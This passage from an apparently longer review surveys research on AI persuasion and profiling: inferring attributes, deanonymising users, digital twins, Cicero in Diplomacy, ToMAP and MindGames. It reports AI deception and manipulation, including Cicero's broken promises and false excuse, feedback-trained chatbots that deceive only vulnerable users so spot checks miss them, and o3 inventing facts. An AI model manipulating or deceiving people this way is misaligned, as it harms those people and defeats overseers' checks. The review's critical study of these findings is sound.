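Unlike the likes formula, which needed thousands of people who had already filled in the questionnaire, a language model can infer attributes from a few paragraphs of someone's writing, with no examples to learn from. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave GPT-4 the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked it to infer eight attributes, including age, sex, location, occupation and income. Its first guess was right about 85% of the time, and one of its top three guesses was right about 95%. In one example, a commuter's complaint about waiting to make a hook turn is a clue to location, because this way of turning across traffic is typical of Melbourne.

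The correct answers in this study came from human readers, who could use a search engine and recorded an attribute only when they found evidence for it. The 85% therefore measures the model's accuracy only on attributes that a patient human could also infer, and people who reveal nothing about themselves don't lower it. GPT-4's main advantage over the human readers was that it was, by the researchers' estimate, about 100 times cheaper and 240 times faster.

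GPT-4 was less accurate at inferring personality, which people seldom state as plainly as everyday facts such as their commute. In *Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users*, Peters and Matz (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 infer personality from the status updates of 1,000 Facebook users. The average correlation with users' own questionnaire scores was 0.29, lower than most of the results from likes. In a later experiment by Peters, Cerf and Matz, a GPT-4 chatbot talked to people. The average correlation was 0.44 when the chatbot was instructed to draw out information about personality, but 0.22 when its instructions put more weight on natural conversation. A persuader who asks the right questions can therefore learn more than one who reads old posts, but the questions may make the purpose more obvious.

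Chatbots also form guesses about their users unprompted, and researchers can detect some of these with probes of a model's internal activity.

### From guesses to dossiers

Many people write under pseudonyms, so a persuader who finds their posts may not know who wrote them. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) tested whether a program using language models could link such posts to their writers. In one test, it had to match accounts on the technology forum Hacker News with LinkedIn profiles. In another, it had to pair the earlier and later parts of individual users' Reddit histories. In the best result, the program found 68% of the true matches, and 90% of the matches it proposed were correct. The best method without a language model found almost none when the same share of its proposed matches had to be correct.

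Newer systems can also find the data themselves. In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent, a language model that can carry out a multi-step search by itself, and had it investigate consenting volunteers. The agent used only sources that anyone can query online. On intrusive questions about the volunteers' families, relationships and whereabouts, it matched professional investigators at one-eighteenth of the cost.

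The volunteers also read dossiers about themselves, which they rated as highly accurate. Their median estimate of the time a person would need to compile one was 30 hours. One dossier contained a home address that the agent had decoded from a family email domain name. Another gave overlapping dates for two relationships, and the volunteer confirmed an infidelity they had thought was well hidden. Volunteers are good judges of whether such statements are true, but an accurate dossier can still omit most of what matters to its subject.

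Phones hold material that no web search would find. In *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (Radway, Robert and colleagues, 2026), 465 people installed an app that asked for access to their contacts, calendar, location and photos. Language models guessed at sensitive characteristics from the data each person agreed to share, and gave a reason for each guess. Even the contact list was informative, because people often use the organisation field to record how they met someone, for example on the dating app Tinder.

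Participants answered a survey about the guesses and became less willing to share their data after seeing them. Radway and colleagues conclude that the system could often make accurate and invasive inferences about the participants and people they knew. The app sent only ten photos per person and the phone's current location, so the researchers expect that a commercial data broker with more computing power could infer more.

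### Telling whether a target is lying

A persuader who learns from a target's replies also has to judge whether those replies are honest, which people do poorly. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 earlier reports and found that people correctly told lies from truths 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

*What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a detective game in which each target held one personal fact and was told either to answer questions about it honestly or to lie. Thirty-five language models and a group of human readers judged 5,060 of these conversations. People were reportedly right 53% of the time, and the best unmodified model about 57%. Open models, which anyone can download and retrain, reached up to 74% after further training on examples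 of the task.

A fine-tuned model may have learned how people lie in this game, and they may lie differently to a salesperson. Even if the model were 74% accurate elsewhere, it would wrongly flag many honest replies wherever lies were rare. Suppose one reply in ten is a lie, and the model is right 74% of the time about both lies and honest replies. Of 1,000 replies, it would flag 74 of the 100 lies and 234 of the 900 honest replies. About three-quarters of the flagged replies would be honest, so a persuader who ignored them all would mostly be discarding good information about the target.

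Language models seem to be much better at getting people to reveal a fact than at judging whether they are telling the truth. In *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen describes other games the same institute ran, in which 16,000 people had an incentive to withhold information from AI partners. Gausen calls the AI systems "superhuman" at extracting that information.

### Simulated copies of individuals

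A digital twin is a language model that is given a long record of what a person has said and answers questions as that person would. If the twin were accurate enough, a persuader could test messages on it before approaching the target.

In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) used a language model to simulate 1,052 Americans. An AI interviewer talked to each person for about two hours, and the model then used the transcript to predict the person's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. Its predictions matched the person's answers 69% of the time. When people retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated their own answers 81% of the time, so the study divides 69 by 81 to give an accuracy of 85%. Simulations based only on demographic facts such as age, sex and race scored 71% on the same scale, 14 points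 lower than those based on interviews.

In *Twin-2K-500* (2025), Toubia, Gui and colleagues built digital twins of 2,058 Americans from their answers to more than 500 survey questions instead of from interviews. The results were similar, with the twins about 72% accurate and people about 82% consistent with their own earlier answers. For a harder test, *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (2025), by Peng, Gui and colleagues, including Toubia, ran 19 new studies on real people and their twins and compared 164 outcomes. The average correlation between a person's answer and the twin's was only about 0.2, which would put a person on the correct side of the average 56% of the time. The detailed personal data helped to show how people differed from one another but did little to improve predictions of a person's exact answer.

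High accuracy and low correlation can occur together because many questions have a popular answer. If 80% of people say yes, a digital twin that always says yes is right 80% of the time but gives no information about who says no. A persuader personalising a message needs to know how people differ, so the correlation is the more relevant figure.

Even a twin that predicted everyone's opinions perfectly might not predict how they would react to a message. The reaction is a difference:

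reaction = the person's rating after the message − the rating the same person would have given without it

Suppose people rate a policy from 0 to 100, and their ratings before any message have a standard deviation (a measure of how widely they spread) of 25 points. A message raises ratings by five points on average, but the size of the change varies between people, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and is unrelated to their starting ratings. A digital twin that adds five points to each person's starting rating will predict the ratings after the message with a correlation of 0.98. But because it predicts the same change for everyone, it can't distinguish people who will react strongly from those who won't move at all. Using it to choose who receives the message would work no better than choosing at random.

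Predicted reactions are also difficult to check. Nobody can both hear a message and not hear it, so one of the two ratings in the formula is always missing. Researchers can therefore test the predictions only on groups. They would have the twins predict who will react strongly, send the message to a random half of the participants, and check whether it changed ratings more among the predicted strong reactors than among the rest.

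Most of the encouraging results concern average reactions. Park and colleagues repeated five published experiments on both the people and their twins. The same four of the five effects appeared in both groups, and the average effect sizes were almost perfectly correlated. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4's predictions of average effects in 70 American survey experiments correlated at 0.85 with the real ones. A persuader can use such predictions to choose the best single message for everybody, which makes it harder for a personalised message to do better.

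### Beliefs that a profile leaves out

The health adviser who wants a student to join the stop-smoking programme could have an accurate dossier of the student's address, family, personality scores and medical history. It would probably not show whether the student expects to gain or lose weight after quitting. Few people write this down, and researchers who test profiles mostly choose attributes they can check, such as age or extraversion. An average accuracy of 85% over eight attributes would help the adviser little if those attributes didn't include the belief that determines whether the student joins.

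Software that inferred a person's intentions perfectly would still often be wrong about their behaviour. Sheeran (2002), in *Intention–Behavior Relations*, combined the results of 422 studies that had asked people what they intended to do and then recorded what they did, and found a correlation of 0.53 between intention and behaviour.

Another approach is to start from a decision and identify the beliefs that bear on it. Chen and colleagues did this for wildfires, representing each belief as a statement such as "my home is in danger" or "I might be injured". Their program uses these beliefs together to predict whether a resident will look for information, wait, prepare or leave. In tests on records of real evacuations, it predicted actions better than earlier methods. The researchers also compared the inferred beliefs with what people had separately reported thinking.

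Researchers have already studied which beliefs matter when people decide whether to flee a fire. For a less well-studied decision, a persuader would first have to work out a list of relevant beliefs, and a program that relies on such a list can't infer a belief that isn't on it. Suppose a resident stays behind because they think no shelter will take their horse. A neighbour would learn this by asking. But if the list covers only danger to people and property, the program will probably infer that the resident feels safe, and a persuader relying on it will send another warning about the fire.

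## Systems that turn a target model into messages

Hadoux and colleagues wrote their list of relevant beliefs by hand for a single question, whether British universities should keep charging students £9,000 a year. Their program asks people which side they are on and then argues for the other side.

### A persuader built by hand

The researchers wrote 146 short arguments using material from newspapers and online forums, and recorded which ones counter which in an argument graph. An arrow from one argument to another marks the first as an objection to the second. The program opens with its claim, for example that universities should keep the fee. The target sees a menu of objections, such as that many students end up in debt, and ticks the ones they agree with. The program replies with counterarguments from the graph, the target sees a menu of objections to those, and this continues until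 one side has no reply left. Targets can't type anything, but they can tick an option to say they disagree for a reason that isn't listed.

The program gives each argument a belief value between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means that the target neither believes nor disbelieves it. It draws these values at random from ratings that 80 other people gave beforehand, instead of asking the target. The raters split into camps over some arguments, so the program stores a distribution of likely values for each argument instead of an average.

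Belief values change as the argument goes on. If the target believes a claim at 0.8 and then meets an objection they believe at 0.6, the program multiplies 0.8 by 1 − 0.6, which cuts belief in the claim to 0.32. In the paper's worked example, a good answer to the objection raises belief to 0.71, which is still below the original 0.8.

A different set of people supplied the data used to predict a target's concerns. At least 40 people labelled each argument with the concerns it touches, such as fairness, employment or student finances. Another 110 ranked the concerns, and on average put education first and government finances last. These 110 also took a ten-item personality test and gave their age, their sex, whether they were students and how many children they had. The researchers used the answers to build decision trees, which sort people into groups through a series of questions. For example,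 the tree that compares "economy" with "fairness" uses scores for conscientiousness and neuroticism, and gives the share of people in each group who ranked one above the other. A new target answers the same questions, and the program uses the trees to find which concerns similar people tend to rank higher.

The program scores a conversation by multiplying how well its arguments fit the target's concerns by how strongly the target believes the claim at the end. For example, a concern score of 0.75 and a final belief of 0.8 give a score of 0.6.

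There are far too many possible conversations to score them all, so before each move the program simulates 1,000 of them using Monte Carlo tree search. In each simulation, it picks an answer, usually one that has done well in earlier simulations but sometimes one it has hardly tried. It then invents a target by drawing belief values from the curves, ranks the objections this target would believe, and keeps a random number of the top-ranked ones, because real people don't voice every objection they have. The conversation's final score counts towards every move in it. After 1,000 simulations, the program sends the answer with the best score. The search took between half a second and five seconds.

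### The tuition-fee experiment

Hadoux and colleagues had 126 people argue with this program and 119 with a version that chose its answers at random. Everyone marked their view of the fee on a slider from −3 to 3 before and after the argument. The tailored program moved people 0.162 points towards its side on average, and the random one moved them 0.139 points. About 52% of the first group and 49% of the second moved towards the program's side, while 41% and 37% moved the other way.

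The researchers still concluded that the tailored program seemed better, though they called the gains modest. They based this conclusion on the change from before to after, which was statistically significant in the tailored group (p = 0.018) but not in the random group (p = 0.836). A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this extreme if the conversations had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

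Each of these p-values compares a group only with itself, so neither tests whether the two groups differ. Suppose one program moves people by 0.2 points and another by 0.1, each with a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 0.1. The first result is significant (p ≈ 0.046) and the second isn't (p ≈ 0.32). But the difference between the programs is 0.1 with a standard error of 0.14, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about half the time.

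The paper doesn't test whether the average change differed between the two groups, but its averages imply that the difference would not have been significant. The difference was 0.023 points. Ignoring direction, people in both groups moved by about 0.3 points on average, which implies a standard error of at least 0.035 for the difference. To be significant, the difference would have needed to be about twice its standard error, or at least about 0.07.

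The p-values also look odd. The random program tried to persuade 25 people to support abolishing the fee, and they moved 0.31 points towards abolition on average, yet the paper gives p = 0.94 for them. A one-sided test for movement away from abolition gives this value, but that is the wrong direction for this group. A test in the right direction gives about 0.06. If the overall test treated these people the same way, it counted successful persuasion as failure, which would help explain why two groups with such similar averages got such different p-values.

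Even if the tailored program had clearly outperformed the random one, this would not have shown that tailoring works, because random answers are a weak baseline. The random program left at least one objection unanswered in 19% of its conversations, compared with 2% for the tailored program. A better baseline would be a program that gives everyone the answer that works best on average, like a volunteer who mentions cancer research to every passer-by. It would need the belief ratings and the search but no personality test.

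About one person in six, across both groups, disagreed with the program at some point for a reason that wasn't among the options listed, even though the researchers had written 146 arguments about a single much-debated policy.

### Cicero and the other players' plans

In free conversation there is no menu, but the target's replies are much harder to interpret. Replies are easier to interpret in a board game, because people's words eventually lead to moves that everyone can see. In Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe before the First World War. Each turn they negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time. Players need allies, because one player's army can support another's, but no promise is binding.

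*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Cicero, a program that Meta built to play the game with people. Cicero first predicts every other player's moves from the board and the conversations so far, considering both how strong each move is and how likely people are to make it. It then chooses its own best move. It also selects, from the moves that the recipient of its next message might plausibly make, the one that would help Cicero most. A language model trained on messages from 40,408 human games turns these two moves into a message. For example, if Cicero is playing Austria and plans to attack Bohemia with Italian support, it might suggest to Italy that both countries could grow quickly by working together. Filters discard messages that are nonsensical, contradict the plan or would be strategically poor. Cicero recalculates the plan whenever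 it sends or receives a message.

Cicero's target model is a forecast of the moves other players intend to make, with no separate record of what they believe or why they want to attack Bohemia. Tying messages to the forecast made them more coherent. Experts checked unfiltered messages written for 126 situations and found 93% consistent with the plan, compared with 76% for a language model that saw neither the plan nor the board.

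Meta entered Cicero in an online league in 2022 without telling the other players it was an AI. Cicero sent 5,277 messages over 40 games, scored more than twice the human average, and finished in the top 10% of those who played more than one game.

A player can also win by moving well, so this result doesn't show that Cicero was good at persuading people. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tried to separate the effect of messages from that of moves by having copies of Cicero play 180 games against one another. In each game, three copies could send messages and four could not. Depending on the game, the messages were full natural language, information about moves only, or random lines from old games. The estimated gain from the best kind of message over random lines was 0.2 territories (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 0.9), compared with 2.8 from playing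 as France instead of Russia. Copies of Cicero may have little to gain from talking to each other because they already predict each other well, so this test alone can't show that talking to people is useless.

The researchers therefore also ran 24 games with people. Players wrote down their intended moves before negotiating, and persuasion counted as successful if a player replaced one of these with a move that someone else had suggested. This measure is stricter than most because it is based on what people did, not how they rated a message. Cicero won nearly every game, but it was less persuasive than the human players, and they could reliably tell which player it was.

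### Did Cicero deceive people?

Bakhtin and colleagues based each message on the move that Cicero intended to make that turn, a choice they said maximised its honesty. The survey *AI Deception* (2023) argues that Cicero deceived people anyway. Its examples include a commitment that Cicero never intended to keep, an alliance with Russia that it broke by attacking, and an outright lie about why it had been offline for ten minutes. The cause was a breakdown, but Cicero's explanation implied that it was a person with a girlfriend.

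Cicero's design allowed all of this. Its plan changed with every message, so a promise that was true when Cicero made it could be false a minute later. Promises about future turns were even less reliable, because Cicero's planner chose only the current move, and a separate program that imitated human players filled in the later ones. When Cicero promised a lasting alliance, it was writing what a person would typically write at that point, and nothing made the planner keep the promise. Some of the filtering also stopped Cicero from warning a neighbour about an attack it was planning, so selective disclosure was a deliberate part of the design.

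The girlfriend story is deceptive by a measure that considers only its effect on the listener's beliefs, such as the one by Abdulhai and colleagues. The case is weaker under definitions that require intention, because the planner chose only moves and the language model was probably imitating the excuses people make. Promising peace when the attack was already planned would be deception under almost any definition.

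Wongkamjan and colleagues found that Cicero was less deceptive than the people it played against. This doesn't contradict *AI Deception*, which collected examples and didn't measure how common they were. The finding also depends on how deception was counted. Their program compared what players said they would do with what they did, and recorded every mismatch as a broken commitment, including honest changes of plan. But it couldn't detect players who misled others without saying anything false, which some of the best human players do deliberately.

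### ToMAP and its simulated targets

Cicero learned to write from millions of human messages. *ToMAP* (Han, Liu and You, 2026) instead trained a persuader without any human conversations, by having it argue with another language model and rewarding it when that model conceded.

ToMAP adds two modules to a small language model that acts as the persuader. The first has the persuader list objections to its claim. If the claim is that the United States doesn't need a vice president, one objection is that somebody must be ready to take over if the president dies. The second module, a small neural network, reads the conversation and estimates how far the target currently agrees with each objection, choosing one of five levels from "disagree" to "agree". It chose correctly 60% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing and 40% for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The persuader then receives the three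 leading objections and the estimate for each, along with the conversation.

Training used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things out and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earns a reward. After each message and reply, the simulated target rated its agreement with the claim and with the claim's opposite, because language models sometimes agree with both. The researchers combined the two ratings into one score from 0 to 1. The reward was the rise in this score divided by the largest rise still possible. A rise of 0.25 therefore earned about 0.33 (0.25 / 0.75) if the target started at 0.25, and 1 if it started at 0.75.

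Han and colleagues trained two different language models in this way, and trained each again without the modules for comparison. After three messages from each side, the first model had shifted its targets' agreement by 17.5 points out of 100 with the modules and 14.6 without. The second had shifted it by 24.4 points with the modules and 21.8 without. Before training, each model had shifted agreement by about 12 points. The modules helped in 13 of 18 combinations of persuader, target and topic set.

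The averages hide large differences between targets. Both persuaders were trained only against Qwen2.5-7B, then tested against it and two other language models. Each number below is an average over three sets of topics.

| Persuader | Against Qwen2.5-7B (used in training) | Against LLaMa3.1-8B | Against Phi-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B, untrained | 8.4 | 5.4 | 21.5 |
| trained without modules | 14.7 | 12.9 | 16.2 |
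| trained with modules | 19.2 | 11.3 | 22.0 |
| LLaMa3.2-3B, untrained | 10.1 | 7.9 | 19.2 |
| trained without modules | 19.0 | 17.7 | 28.6 |
| trained with modules | 23.8 | 18.9 | 30.4 |

Against the target used in training, the modules added between four and five points to each persuader's score. Against LLaMa3.1-8B, they lowered one persuader's score by 1.6 points and raised the other's by 1.2. Ordinary training made the first persuader worse against Phi-4 (last column) than it had been with no training, apparently because it had learned what works on one particular language model. This is the most worrying result for anyone who wants to train on simulated targets.

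Making the target model more accurate barely helped the first persuader. When the researchers replaced its estimates, which were right 60% of the time, with the target's true attitudes, the persuader's average shift against its training target rose only from 19.2 to 19.4 points. With the list of objections but no estimates, the shift fell to 11.9, which is lower than for training without either module. It is hard to see why rough estimates should matter so much when perfect ones add so little. The averages come from three rounds of test conversations, which don't show how much the results would vary if the researchers repeated the training.

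A target model also didn't help a persuader that hadn't learned to use one. Giving the untrained Qwen2.5-3B the same objections and estimates changed its average shift from 8.4 points to 8.2. This may be relevant to trials in which researchers give a language model a profile of the target and find little benefit. However, larger language models did gain about a point from the information in two or three cases.

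Han and colleagues had human experts read 100 of the conversations and guess the simulated target's final attitude. The guesses matched the target's own rating 78% of the time. This shows that the ratings fit the transcripts, but not that a person in the target's place would have changed their mind.

ToMAP may work less well on people than on simulated targets. The simulated targets initially opposed each claim because they were instructed to, and they had nothing to lose by giving in. Some were also much easier to move than others. In one example, ToMAP argued against a higher minimum wage with all three, and one moved towards its view, one didn't move and one moved away. ToMAP's list of objections may also match people's less closely. Han and colleagues found that the list closely resembled the reasons the simulated targets gave when asked directly, as one might expect of language models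 trained on similar text. A student who won't give up smoking for fear of losing weight may have an objection that no language model would put in its top three. Other researchers have tested persuasion-specific training on people.

### Inferring beliefs in words

ToMAP's estimates cover only the objections it generated in advance. *Think Thrice Before You Speak* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) has a language model describe the target's beliefs in its own words. It uses the established belief-desire-intention scheme for describing agents, in which beliefs lead to desires, desires to intentions and intentions to actions. The program works backwards from what the target says, much as inverse planning does. It summarises the target's apparent intention, classifies the desire as unwilling, hesitant or willing, and states the beliefs behind it. It then chooses one of nine strategies, such as giving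 an example or asking what worries the target.

At each stage the program looks up similar moments in a store of 404 labelled conversations. In one test, Mary urges John to study online privacy before a job interview, and he replies that he isn't sure how relevant it is. Four of the five most similar moments were labelled "unwilling", so that label got 80% of the vote. The program averaged this with the language model's probabilities and picked "unwilling", which matched the official answer.

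On 100 new conversations, the program identified the desire correctly 72.8% of the time, scored 54.6% on beliefs and chose the expected strategy 39.8% of the time. GPT-5 without the store scored 71.6%, 21.8% and 22.8%. These figures partly measure how well a program has learned the labelling rules. GPT-5 labelled John "hesitant", a natural reading of "I'm not sure", but the rules required "unwilling" because he had said nothing positive about the idea. The "expected" strategy is the one the persuader in the conversation used, whether or not it was a good choice.

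Ma and colleagues also tried the program on six volunteers, who each chose five topics. Five graduate students judged the program more persuasive than GPT-5 in 43% of cases and less persuasive in 26%. The researchers did not measure whether the volunteers changed their minds.

### Manipulation learned from user feedback

These programs were all built to persuade. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train language models solely to win approval from simulated users, much as a company might train a chatbot on thumbs-up ratings. The settings included therapy-style conversations, help with bookings and requests for advice about harmful habits. The chatbots learned to manipulate and deceive users when that won approval, for instance by telling a user that a booking had gone through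 when it hadn't.

In one version of the experiment, only 2% of the simulated users would reward manipulation. The chatbots learned to pick out these vulnerable users from cues in the conversation and manipulated them, while treating the others properly. In effect, the chatbots had acquired a target model that nobody had designed and that existed only as a difference in behaviour. Such a chatbot is hard to catch by spot checks, because someone who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user.

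The researchers tried two remedies, adding ordinary safety training and having another language model filter out bad examples. Each helped in some settings, but in others the chatbots learned subtler forms of manipulation. Because the users were simulated, it is hard to say how far these results apply to real products. The researchers decided which users were vulnerable and gave the chatbots cues for identifying them, but real people's weaknesses may be less obvious or less consistent.

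### Explicit and learned target models

An advantage of an explicit target model is that people can read it. If someone complains about a message from the tuition-fee program, its developers can look up which concerns it attributed to that person and which personality test answers led to them. ToMAP's developers could read the three objections and the estimates, but not how the persuader used them, because that depends on millions of learned numbers. Williams and colleagues' chatbots have no such model to read, so an investigator would have to guess which differences between users matter, then send the same request from many different kinds of user and compare the replies.

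A target model can be readable and still be wrong. The tuition-fee program's belief values look like facts about the target, but they came from other people's opinions. Cicero's plans were also readable, and someone reading one would see a planned attack on an ally, but not that a promise about next year had come from a part of the program that had no influence on next year's moves.

Hand-built models also need a lot of human labour. The tuition-fee program relied on roughly 1,700 sets of answers from survey participants, as well as hand-written arguments, and hardly any of this would help it argue about smoking. Ma and colleagues needed people to check the labels on every turn of 504 conversations. Training ToMAP took about 22 hours on five graphics cards, with a list of debate topics and no human ratings, and the resulting model could argue about any topic. Simulated targets are therefore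 attractive despite their faults, because a persuader can learn from thousands of conversations with them before it talks to people.

The evidence from real people is thin for both kinds. The hand-built program did not do detectably better than random answers when tested on 245 people. Cicero beat people at Diplomacy, but persuasion seems to have contributed little to its success. ToMAP's results and those of Williams and colleagues come entirely from simulated targets. None of these studies compared a tailored message with the best generic one on real people, which a persuader would need to know to decide whether a target model is worth using.

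## Games that test planning around a target's mind

In a game, researchers can set what the target knows and wants, then check whether a persuader found this out and used it. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) introduced such a game, MindGames, to test theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge and desires to others and reason using those attributions.

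Psychologists often test theory of mind with a story. Sally puts her marble in a basket and leaves the room, and while she is away somebody moves it to a box. The person being tested has to say where Sally will look for it. A language model can answer correctly by applying the rule that people look for things where they last saw them, without considering what Sally believes. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, call this associative theory of mind, because it only links cues to what people tend to do. Causal theory of mind treats Sally's belief and her wish for the marble as causes of her behaviour, which also shows how to change that behaviour, for example by telling her about the box. Planning theory of mind uses a causal model in this way to choose what to say or do to another person.

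### How MindGames works

A persuader and a target discuss three policy proposals. Each proposal increases, decreases or doesn't affect each of three attributes, so there are nine facts about the proposals' effects. The persuader knows all nine and has eight short messages to persuade the target to choose a particular proposal. The target knows only five of the facts, and may like, dislike or not care about each attribute.

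In the 2026 paper's example, the proposals concern AI policy, and the attributes are the safety and control of language models, the speed of their development, and public trust in them. The target likes all three attributes. The persuader wants proposal A, but the target initially prefers C. The target doesn't know that A speeds up development, that C reduces safety, or that B speeds up development and increases trust.

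Suppose a proposal gains a point for each known effect that the target likes and loses one for each that it dislikes. If A starts at zero, the example implies these scores:

| What the target has learned | A | B | C | Target chooses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing yet | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| A speeds up development, C reduces safety | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| All four missing facts | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

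Disclosing only one of the two winning facts would leave A tied with C, and the target sticks with its first choice in a tie. The persuader therefore has to disclose both facts and say nothing about B. By Sobel's definitions, this selective disclosure both deceives and damages the target, who would have chosen B if told everything. The target still ends up better off than with C.

Every game has this structure, so disclosing everything always loses. Disclosing facts at random seldom works either. If a persuader picks a fact at random n times, the chance of winning is

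(7/9)^n × [1 − 2(6/7)^n + (5/7)^n]

The first part is the chance of avoiding the two facts that would make the target choose the third proposal. The part in brackets is the chance of then having disclosed both winning facts. The result peaks at 7.5% when n = 6.

In the shown condition, the persuader can see what the target knows and values. There are only 16 combinations of the four missing facts, so a persuader can work out which facts to disclose and win with one message. In the hidden condition, the persuader has to ask what the target knows and likes, decide when it has learned enough, and choose what to disclose.

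Moore and colleagues ran three experiments with o3, a model that OpenAI released in April 2025 and that reasons at length before it answers. The table gives the share of games each persuader won, with the number of games in brackets.

| Target | Persuader | Shown | Hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rational program | o3 | 65% (about 200) | 6% (about 200) |
| Rational program | People | 22% (199) | 29% (202) |
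| People playing assigned roles | o3 | 66% (35) | 51% (43) |
| People playing assigned roles | People | 35% (62) | 34% (44) |
| People with their own values | o3 | 94% (18) | 43% (23) |
| People with their own values | People | 54% (48) | 37% (57) |

### Persuading a rational program

The rational program always chose the best proposal according to its values and the facts it had. It believed every fact it heard and answered questions truthfully, but it never volunteered anything, and rhetoric had no effect on it. The human results came from 124 people who had played against the program for the 2025 paper.

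In the hidden condition, o3 did no better than random disclosure. It averaged 4.7 questions and 5.3 disclosures per game, while people averaged 6.1 questions and 2.5 disclosures, close to the two that are enough to win. People also adapted more to what they already knew. When they could see the target's knowledge and values, they asked 2.7 fewer questions per game, while o3 asked 1.4 fewer.

In one hidden game, o3 spent its first three messages praising proposal A for speeding up development and increasing public trust. It didn't ask whether the target liked these effects until its fourth message, and the target disliked both. o3 then argued that fast progress was good anyway, and later made up sizes for the effects so that the arithmetic favoured A. The made-up sizes didn't help, because the program counted all effects equally.

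In the 2025 paper, an older reasoning model, o1-preview, had shown a similar pattern, winning 78% of games in the shown condition but not reliably beating chance in the hidden one. People's success in hidden games rose from 0% after one message to 29% after eight, whereas the language models did about as well with one message as with eight. In roughly an eighth of its hidden games, o1-preview disclosed so much that the target settled on the third proposal, after which nothing could change its choice.

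Strangely, people did no better when they could see the target's mind. Some players won every game and others won none, and Moore and colleagues suspect that many didn't fully take in the instructions. So some people can plan around a target's mind under these rules, but the 29% is a poor estimate of how many can.

### Persuading people

In the role-play experiment, people took the program's place. The researchers recruited 152 people as persuaders and targets. They told each target what to like and dislike, and paid them a bonus for choosing the best proposal by those values. The experiment with people's own values had 79 participants. Targets first answered a survey about what they wanted, and in the shown condition the persuader saw their answers. In this experiment, a persuader could also win by changing what the target cared about.

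o3 became much more successful in the hidden condition, although it asked even less. In the role-play experiment it averaged 0.4 questions and 4.4 disclosures per hidden game, and won 51% of them. With people's own values, it made about five disclosures per game whether or not it could see those values. Human persuaders also mostly stopped asking, and averaged 1.6 questions per hidden game in the role-play experiment, compared with 6.1 against the program.

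Moore and colleagues then worked out what the rational program would have chosen after each conversation. In the hidden role-play games, o3 persuaded 51% of its human targets but would have persuaded the program only 2% of the time. People volunteered information about themselves, which the program never did, but this can't fully explain the gap, because if o3 had used that information to pick the right facts, those facts would have convinced the program too.

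Carelessness by the targets doesn't explain the result either. In the role-play experiment, targets never made a worse choice than the program would have. They made the same choice in 61% of games, a different but equally good one in 20% and a better one in 19%. When two proposals were equally good, the program kept its first choice, while a person might switch to please the persuader.

o3 also told people things that weren't in the game. In one conversation about ocean energy, it said that proposal B's turbines would act as artificial reefs and that 2% of the project's revenue would restore kelp beds and coral. The game specified only whether each proposal would increase or decrease things like energy production and the health of marine ecosystems. The target asked several sensible questions, got a confident answer to each, and chose B. The researchers' count of disclosures covers facts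 from the game, so it leaves out inventions like these, and nobody has measured how much of o3's success came from them.

### Whether o3 planned around its targets

Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 persuades people with rhetoric and a large amount of information, without a causal model of their minds. They attribute associative theory of mind to o3, and both associative and causal theory of mind to people. They also acknowledge that o3's results could reflect weak planning or memory, or a mismatch between how o3 and the program converse.

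The replayed conversations don't distinguish o3 from people. By the same test, human persuaders would have convinced the program in 2% of the hidden role-play games and none of the shown ones, although people won 22% to 29% of games played directly against the program. Moore and colleagues infer that people can plan around a target's mind but seldom do so when an easier method works. The same could be true of o3, so the replays show how it persuaded people but not whether it can plan this way.

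The replays may also underestimate both. GPT-4o labelled which messages disclosed a fact, and a person who checked 74 messages found that it had missed 8 of the 34 that disclosed one. A persuader playing against the program could see that a fact hadn't registered and repeat it. If the researchers used the same labels in the replays, a missed fact would be lost there.

The main evidence against o3 is therefore its score of 6% in hidden games against the program. This target may put language models at a disadvantage, because they learn from human conversations, in which people usually say what they want without being interrogated. People did better against the same unhelpful program, but that shows only that they adapted to it.

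Variants of the 2025 game are more informative. When o1-preview had to choose its moves from a menu that included asking about the target's knowledge and values, it won 80% of hidden games, about as many as in the shown condition. After seeing an example of a well-played game, it won 60%. A written hint that it might ask questions didn't help. Each version had only 20 games, so the true win rate with the menu could plausibly be from 58% to 92%, but even the low end is far above the model's usual result.

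This suggests that o1-preview could use the answers and mainly failed to ask for them. Moore and colleagues argue that knowing to ask is an essential part of theory of mind. That is reasonable for a persuader who has to work out unaided that the target's mind matters. But if a menu fixes the problem, the model probably had some usable picture of how knowledge and values lead to a choice. Nobody has reported the same test on o3.

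The evidence that o3 wins by saying more is also weak. After the researchers controlled for the persuader and the condition, the number of facts disclosed didn't predict success in either experiment with human targets. In the role-play experiment, longer messages were associated with less success. o3's messages were two to three times as long as people's, so it may have won despite their length.

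Exclusions and small samples make the results with human targets less certain. Moore and colleagues dropped games in which the target's opening choice didn't match the target's values. This removed 182 of 413 games in the role-play experiment and 224 of 422 in the experiment with people's own values, including 125 of the 166 games that o3 completed. o3's win rates of 94% and 43% therefore come from 17 wins in 18 games (95% confidence interval roughly 74% to 99%) and 10 wins in 23 games (26% to 63%). Both intervals treat the games as independent, although the same people played several games.

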